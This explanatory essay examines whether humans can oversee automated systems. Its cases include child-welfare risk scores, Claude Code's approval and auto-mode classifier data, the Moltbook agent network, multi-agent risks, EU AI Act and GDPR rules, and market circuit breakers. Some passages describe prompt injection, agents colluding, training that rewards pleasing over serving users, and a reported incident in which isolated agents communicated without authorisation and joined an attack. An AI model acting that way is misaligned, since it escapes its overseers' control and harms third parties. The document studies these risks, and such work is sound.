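*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more capable reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a computer-generated score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

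The county later discovered that a technical fault had replaced some of the data with zeros, so some scores were wrong. Most were close to the correct figure, but others were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers had done.

The hotline workers were good at spotting risk that the computer had missed. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for other cases with the same displayed scores. The investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had recognised real problems.

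The reviewers were less successful with false alarms. The computer flagged some cases as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss. Reviewers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Except among the highest scores, they didn't noticeably discount overstated scores. There is also no sign that they discovered the fault in the program. They saw only the score, not the data behind it, so they could correct a case without learning that the program needed repair.

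A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that people can use such scores well. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports that teams of about five social workers discussed at morning meetings. The teams could see a risk score for randomly chosen families. They were free to ignore the score, but looked at it in at least 73% of those cases.

Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. The workers didn't simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes.

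Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical limits prevented them from testing a group in which the score alone determined the decision.

### When does review work?

The Allegheny workers had information that the program lacked. They could hear what the caller said and look up the original records, which still contained the correct data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado got almost all of its information through its machine.

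But access to better information isn't enough, because the students in Skitka's experiment had accurate instruments in front of them and still followed the aid. They had to turn their attention from the moving target to check a gauge, whereas hotline workers listened to the caller as part of their job. An independent source is probably most useful when the reviewer has to consult it anyway, preferably before seeing the machine's answer.

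Experience may also have helped, since the Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well, which is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators. They also note research in which pilots in modern cockpits relied on automated cues instead of looking for information, so experience does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors.

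The workers also had a manageable number of cases and the authority to disagree, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation rests on a comparison of very different jobs.

### Responsibility without control

A government can require human review without establishing that any of these conditions hold. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they depend on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, such a policy can do more harm than having none. The promise of a reviewer reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If the system then harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer.

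Green wants agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

The first part of Green's argument rests on experiments like those on risk scores, and the child-welfare studies show that it doesn't hold everywhere. The claim that review gives cover to bad systems is mainly about how institutions behave. Robodebt supports it only partly, because the review that ministers used to defend the scheme was the Ombudsman's, and the scheme had removed most of its own reviewers. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, since an agency whose reviewers are effective should be able to show it.

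Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such promises "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports this.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human operators can take the blame for accidents they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes over the design of the systems that had confused them.

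The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position, because other people had disabled the warning and the telephone lines before he gave his instruction.

Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but they don't show how often this happens. Sometimes the organisation bears the loss, as Knight Capital did after its router ran out of control. An operator may also deserve blame if she understood the system and had a fair chance to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition helps to separate these cases because it requires the same person to be able to understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

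### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and take it further, summarising their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They reason that a user who wants an agent to finish a task is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than she can read them, and its repeated requests for permission tire her until she approves them with little thought. She also gets less practice at the task itself, so she becomes worse at recognising mistakes.

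Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce this decline. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that reveal awkward details. Later users would then find mistakes even harder to see.

There is good evidence that people over-rely on machines, and some evidence that their unaided skill can fall. But the paper contains no new data, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not people who supervise an agent for months. The Norwegian colonoscopy results also cast doubt on whether the damage is always lasting. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

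They propose changes both to the software and to the overseer's job:

- The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent presents a complete piece of work for review instead of asking about every small step, but still stops before an action with serious consequences.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.
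- The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it, and her employer doesn't reward her for speed.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether she finds them.

Planted errors would let managers measure reviewers' performance directly. If a reviewer found 14 out of 20, they would have reason to think she was also missing a substantial share of similar real errors. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Some distrust may be useful, since students in Skitka's first experiment who thought the aid was often wrong tended to obey fewer false instructions. Too much, however, would lead reviewers to overturn correct answers, so employers would need to count those mistakes as well as the errors reviewers caught.

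Measuring reviewers has other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to judge staff, who might then learn to wait a few seconds before clicking "approve".

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines give people results to assess, while agents take actions for people to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The two tools do differ, but only long-term studies could show whether people will adapt to agents.

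Others expect that better explanations and better records of what agents do will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary. But a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and a persuasive explanation may make her trust a wrong answer. Better software can't shorten her shift or give her practice at the underlying work.

The most ambitious objection is that developers will align AI systems with human wishes so reliably that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on the approval of worn-out users could teach a system to please them instead of serving them well. Developers could avoid that problem by using other AI systems to judge the results. Mitchell and colleagues think this would make human feedback less able to correct the system, because people would make even fewer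 of the judgements that shape it.

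## Are people in the loop when AI agents deal with other AI agents?

An overseer who tires of reading one agent's work has a harder job when that agent also receives messages from other agents. Any message may change what the agent does next, and the overseer may read neither the message nor the reply. People usually set up such agents and can often stop them, but they approve fewer individual steps than they did a year ago. The best measurements of this decline come from programmers who each direct a coding agent. The best-studied case of agents dealing with one another is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026.

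### How a message becomes an instruction

A language model continues one long text that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has opened and the results of the agent's earlier steps. When the continuation calls for a tool, such as a program that sends email, the agent's software runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

An AI model receives messages from other agents as text, just as it receives the user's request. Developers train models to give these messages less weight than the user's request, but the training is imperfect, and a model can treat information from another agent as an instruction. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is known as prompt injection.

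Suppose the supermarket and the wholesaler replace their programs with agents. The supermarket's agent asks for 100 cartons of milk. The wholesaler's agent replies that stocks are low and that shops ordering 300 today will get priority next week. The supermarket's agent orders 300. Nobody at the supermarket asked for that many, but the manager had told the agent never to run out of milk, and the reply gave it a reason to order more.

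The manager can enter this exchange at several points:

- At setup, she chooses the agent's goal and writes its standing instructions.
- Through permissions, she limits which tools it can use, how much it can order and from whom.
- By approval, she lets a particular order go out or refuses it.
- By interruption, she stops the agent while it is working.
- In a later audit, she reads the record and changes the setup or the permissions.

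She is in the loop when she approves her agent's actions, on the loop when she can interrupt them in time, and over the loop when she sets the agent up, decides its permissions and audits it. All of these give her power over her own agent. She can refuse the 300 cartons, but she can't change what the wholesaler's agent writes to the next shop.

### How often do users approve or interrupt?

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings, and the user could interrupt it at any time.

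Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

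Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. The reasons for the interruptions partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which they could hardly have done without following the work.

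But a rate of 9% doesn't show whether users were watching closely during the other 91% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users gave the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits.

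Most turns were short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. For some actions, though, the length of the turn hardly matters. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so a user who sees the command only as it runs is out of the loop for that deletion.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A question brings a person back into the loop, but only if the agent detects that it needs an answer.

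Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to involve a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. The 73% is imprecise because Claude classified the calls, the researchers couldn't check them by hand under privacy rules, and "in some way" covers more than approval of each action. Some customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. A more useful finding is that people were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a mistake is probably harder to spot afterwards.

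### A program takes over the approvals

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve each step. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, a second program called a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

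Its main argument was that users approved requests out of habit. They accepted 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of the actions were bad. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted, so they evidently did object when they had something substantial to read. Many had already stopped using permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off.

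To measure how well people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. While they worked on a coding task, one routine request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repeated approvals wear people down.

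Testers refused only six commands that the classifier let through. Together, a person and the classifier would therefore have caught 943 commands and missed 110. In this test, adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic designed this test of its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than developers would with their own work. But the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have helped the testers. Data from real sessions are consistent with the test's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may do so because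 their work is riskier.

Anthropic's staff evidently trust the arrangement, since they told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In Floridi's terms, a third-order technology has replaced the human approver between the agent and its tools. People are then out of the loop for individual steps, and they are on the loop only if they watch. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning. The engineers are over the loop while they sleep and in the loop for the code's release.

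### Moltbook and the regularity test

Most of these figures describe a person and the agent that works for her, but on Moltbook agents deal with one another. The site resembles the discussion forum Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote, but people can read. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it at set intervals, an event its developers call a heartbeat. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file, and the agent can then post without asking her.

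Within days, agents appeared to have discovered that they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. But owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security hole let people post as any agent, so readers could not tell from a post whether a person had been involved.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at the timing of posts instead. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever she happens to think of something. The measure was:

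coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 hours between posts scores 0.16 for irregularity. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.5. Li treated regular accounts, those scoring below 0.5, as autonomous and irregular accounts, those scoring above 1, as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between.

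Li then traced six well-known themes to the accounts that first posted about them, none of which was clearly regular. The claims of consciousness, the new religion and the promotion of cryptocurrencies began with irregular accounts, and the first attack on humanity came from an account in the middle range. Posts attacking humanity fell to about a seventh of their earlier share after a shutdown in early February, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Li takes this as a sign that people had been prompting those posts. Posts about "my human" echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions. The origin of the agents' supposed secret language remained unclear.

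These findings make the famous posts poor evidence of what agents do on their own, but they don't show how much people contributed to the posts. An owner might have written a whole manifesto, typed a one-line request, or given her agent a dramatic personality and left it to post.

### How far can the timing be trusted?

Li's percentages cover only the 18% of accounts that had posted often enough. The 1,510 regular accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts in the data. Li also had no posts known to come from human prompting to test the method on.

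The shutdown was the main substitute check on the method, but Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but writes elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the times in the description of the data, from 31 January to 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Another passage gives a start on 1 February, which would fit the 44-hour figure. These contradictions leave the method without a dependable check.

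A larger problem is that a scheduled agent can look irregular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that Moltbook changed the interval between heartbeats from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the two weeks that Li studied. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for five days before the change and five days after it, with no human involvement, would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.24, so Li's test would count it as human-influenced. Few agents posted that often, but a smaller change of pace could also move an agent out of the regular group.

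Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals. The agents worked in bursts and then went quiet, but many of their actions were less than a second apart, too fast for a person working by hand. This study counted comments as well as posts, so its results don't directly contradict Li's figures, but they show that irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is operating an agent.

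The opposite mistake is to assume that agents acted on their own when a person had automated the campaign. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main comment analysis, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single person ran all four, which would make the comments part of a human campaign even though nobody approved them one by one.

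Even the number of people behind the agents is uncertain. The security company Wiz, which Li cites, found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched agents to 106,916 accounts on the social network X, found almost exactly one agent per account, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had no description and the default picture, so one person could have opened many of them.

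### Did the agents respond to one another?

Whoever prompted the posts, the agents could still have influenced each other afterwards. One sign of this would be reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that go both ways. A link goes both ways if agent A comments on agent B's post and B also responds to A at some point. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) measured reciprocity over the site's first three and a half days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured it over the first month.

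| Study | Period in 2026 | Comments collected | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

On human networks, the figure is usually between 20% and 70%. Li's result is probably too low, because the data include only about one in nine comments, and a missing reply makes a two-way link look one-way. However, the two largest collections also give about 3%.

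Conversations were also short. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and the average comment received 0.07 replies. At that rate, 100 comments lead to 7 replies, and those 7 lead to about half a reply in total, so a feedback loop dies out almost immediately.

Low reciprocity doesn't rule out influence, since people learn from writers who never answer them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, therefore tested whether agents changed what they wrote. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups and checked whether each group moved towards the most popular posts in the previous group and away from the least popular. The groups did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the popularity scores at random. The researchers also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's later posts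 were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than to a randomly chosen one from the same day. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

Feng and colleagues concluded instead that agents respond strongly to rewards. They tested whether more than half of an agent's posts came after its most popular one. This is weak evidence, because an agent whose most popular post happened to come early would pass the test even if votes had no effect on it.

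Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents noticed spam. On 9 February, automated messages for creating a digital token made up 96% of the day's posts. In communities unrelated to such tokens, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the spam, 305 of which contained a complaint. Some owners may have prompted these complaints, but they were at least about what other agents had posted.

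Both findings can be true, because an agent may react to a post in front of it and still write about its usual subjects the next day. The studies rule out a large population of agents steadily changing one another, but only for this site and these months.

### Who wrote the agents' instructions?

The strongest influence Zerhoudi and colleagues found came from the people who ran Moltbook. Each agent regularly fetched a file from the site's server and followed it as a checklist. The researchers recovered old versions of this file and two others from a web archive, then compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change.

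On 8 February, Moltbook restricted new accounts, and their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, it rewrote the checklist to include an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice had much less effect. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but 97% of comments received no upvotes. After the new checklist included an explicit instruction to upvote, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

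These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly. Some limits would also have worked even if no agent had read them, because the server could refuse the extra posts. The changes could also backfire. In late February, Moltbook made agents solve a puzzle before their posts became visible and relaxed its advice about whom to follow. The number of posts more than doubled, and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%.

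The site's operators were therefore over the loop for the whole population, though they couldn't reliably get the results they wanted. An agent's owner had less control than she may have realised. She had installed the agent and could switch it off, but a company could rewrite the agent's checklist at any time without her approval. Even an agent that posted at perfectly regular intervals, without prompting from its owner, was following instructions that other people had written.

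### Can well-behaved agents form a badly behaved group?

Lewis Hammond and colleagues argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that testing agents one at a time can't show that a group of them is safe. They describe three ways a group can fail even when no agent is faulty by itself. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Bariach and Law made a similar case in the magazine Noema in November 2026.

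Strictly, the argument is that each action can be acceptable on its own while the combined effect is harmful. The forty supermarkets that doubled their milk orders are an invented example. The German petrol stations are better evidence, as are the simulated sellers and traders that learned to hold back from competing. These cases show that the problem is real for programs that set prices or trade, where each program's profit depends directly on what the others do.

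Moltbook offers little support for the strict form of the claim, that well-behaved agents can cause harm in combination. Tens of thousands of agents met there, but they mostly didn't engage with what the others wrote. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to rate posts and comments, and found that ten accounts had written about a fifth of those rated toxic, manipulative or malicious. This looks more like the work of a few badly behaved accounts than the result of good ones interacting. But the agents on Moltbook had no common task and little to gain from each other's messages, so their lack of engagement is a poor guide to how agents that have both would interact.

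A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. According to the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated without authorisation, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. Agents that join an attack are not well behaved, so this case doesn't support the strict argument. It does fit the looser argument that agents may do things in groups that tests of a single agent don't reveal.

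Developers can partly answer the looser argument by including other agents' messages in their tests. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This kind of test measures whether one agent resists hostile text, but not what happens when forty agents respond sensibly to honest text.

Human approval and the classifier that replaces it have the same limitation, because both check one agent's actions at a time. Overcoming it would require someone to look at all the agents together. Moltbook's operators could do that because every message passed through their server. When agents from different companies deal directly with each other, and in some cases pay each other, there may be nobody who can see all of them.

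## Which rules and safeguards keep people in control?

European law mostly regulates interacting systems one at a time, requiring that a person can watch each system, overrule it or reconsider its decision. Stock exchanges have added rules that apply to all the systems trading on them, with automatic halts when prices move too far. This approach suits fast machines better, but it works only against harms that somebody has thought to measure in advance.

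### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The stand-alone uses on its list include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the rule on human oversight. It requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

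- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action, so an overseer on the loop can satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a list of names. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

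Article 14's requirement for a safe state is a good one, because a designer who followed it would have had to think about where the Boeing 737 MAX's cutout switches left the tail. The requirement for awareness of automation bias is weaker, since none of the warnings in Skitka's second experiment helped people notice events that the machine had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer who understands automation bias may still approve too much if her employer gives her 400 cases a day.

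Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities. The requirement for authority matters because the Michigan staff who collected supposed debts had no power to stop a collection. But neither article limits the number of cases per overseer or requires the organisation to measure how many errors an overseer catches. Ben Green wanted that kind of evidence before an agency relied on human review.

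### When the rule takes effect

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the EU adopted in July, moved the date. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, sets these deadlines:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
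| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly |

A welfare agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could have almost three years before the oversight rules apply. The rules might never apply to a credit program that a bank starts using the same month, if the bank doesn't change the program's design.

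According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay is meant to give the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. In practice, the meaning of "effectively overseen" may depend more on those standards than on Article 14 itself.

### One overseer for each system

The AI Act requires a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. This requirement helps when the whole chain is inside one product, as when a vane sent its reading to MCAS and MCAS moved the tail.

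It doesn't help when finished systems with different owners meet in a market. Share trading and shop prices aren't on the high-risk list. Even if they were, each of forty supermarkets would have its own overseer, and no one would have to add up the stores' milk orders. Users must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so investigators might be able to reconstruct what happened, but each overseer would still see only their own part of it.

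### Who decides when a score decides?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 goes further than the AI Act by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone about a person, if they have legal consequences for her or affect her about as seriously. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and insist that a human intervene. These rights don't guarantee that a human reviews the decision before it takes effect.

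The rule is meant for cases like Robodebt's automatic debts, although those arose outside Europe. In the EU, the government would have needed a law that authorised such decisions and protected the people affected. Adding a clerk to click "confirm" would not have avoided this requirement, because guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

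In a chain, however, each company can say that another one made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

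The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. It relied partly on the meaning of "decision" and partly on the consequences of a narrower reading. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, so the score effectively determined the outcome. If only the lender's last step counted as a decision, the woman would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

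This is a sensible way to deal with two machines in a row because it places responsibility where the result is determined. It is harder to apply to longer chains. The agency's legal position depends on what its customers do with the score, which it may not know. If one bank automatically rejects every low scorer and another has staff compare the score with recent payslips, the same score would be a decision at the first bank but only evidence at the second. If a lender's program combined small contributions from ten data companies, it might not draw strongly on any of them. The program's refusal would still be an automated decision, but the lender might be unable to explain it.

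A later ruling reduces that last problem. In February 2025, the same court decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a customer had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data was actually used, and that a formula alone is not enough.

Article 22 protects identifiable people from serious decisions. It barely covers small harms spread across many people, such as a petrol price three cents too high, or a share price that collapses because many programs sell at once.

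### Limits that act by themselves

After the crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's failure two years later, financial regulators and exchanges relied more on safeguards that need no quick human decision:

| Safeguard | Who sets it | What triggers it | Who restarts activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker or trading firm, as regulators require | An order that is too large, too far from the current price, or over a credit limit | Staff correct the order or change the limit |
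| Price band for one share (US) | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | The price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | The share's main exchange, by auction after at least five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | The exchanges, after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall |
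| Kill switch (EU rules) | The trading firm and the trading venue | A person uses it, or a preset condition is met | The firm or venue, once it is satisfied that trading is safe |

For large companies, the price band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Market-wide falls of 7% and 13% don't trigger a trading halt in the last 35 minutes of a normal day. The older market-wide threshold was a 10% fall in a different index, and the 2010 crash fell just short of that.

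The American rule that requires brokers to use pre-trade limits dates from November 2010, and the SEC brought its first case under it against Knight. Knight had a limit that was not connected, which shows why a regulator who relies on preset limits has to check that they are switched on.

Under EU rules that have applied since 2018, a trading firm must count how many times a program has repeated the same strategy, and after a set number the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The shutdown is automatic because it has to be fast, but a person handles the restart because somebody has to find out what went wrong first. A limit of this kind could have stopped Knight's router.

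Market-wide circuit breakers are less demanding. Trading resumes when the time is up, whether or not anyone has understood the fall.

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders but doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have avoided most of its loss but still owned many shares it didn't want. A firm that switches itself off also takes its buying out of the market, as happened in 2010.

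### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5% after a heavy fall in Chinese shares. The drop was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, but the price bands for individual securities halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by the SEC's staff.

Most of those halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares had opened late or were halted, so market makers couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and many held back from trading. About a fifth of the funds fell by 20% or more at some point, compared with about a twentieth of ordinary companies' shares.

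The bands then slowed the recovery. If a fund's price has wrongly fallen by 30%, it must rise by 43% to get back to where it started. If a band limits each rise to 10%, the recovery takes four steps, with a pause of at least five minutes whenever the price gets stuck at the band's edge.

Each halt followed a rule that was reasonable for a single share. But the safeguards were automated systems too, and their effects on one another made the morning worse. The exchanges later agreed on a common procedure for reopening after a halt. If buyers and sellers are still far apart on price, the procedure extends the pause and widens the range of acceptable prices in steps.

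### March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker had a much better test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It halted all American share trading on four days in March 2020, the first such halts since 1997:

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

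Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. The halts stopped all trading at once, so funds didn't keep trading while the shares they held were paused. In 2021 a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the circuit breakers had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm.

Some of the group's members ran the rules it was judging, and nobody can know what the market would have done without those rules. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it was when the halt began. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because share prices had good reason to fall that month and a circuit breaker is meant to give people time to think, not to control prices.

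### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A circuit breaker could in principle cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash today. She may sell now rather than risk a trading halt, and if enough people do the same, their selling pushes the index down to the 7% threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can lower prices, make them more volatile near the threshold, and raise the chance of reaching it.

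In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after the index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after it fell 7%. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, trading ended for the day after about half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Prices were falling for other reasons too, but sellers had a strong reason to hurry because they knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

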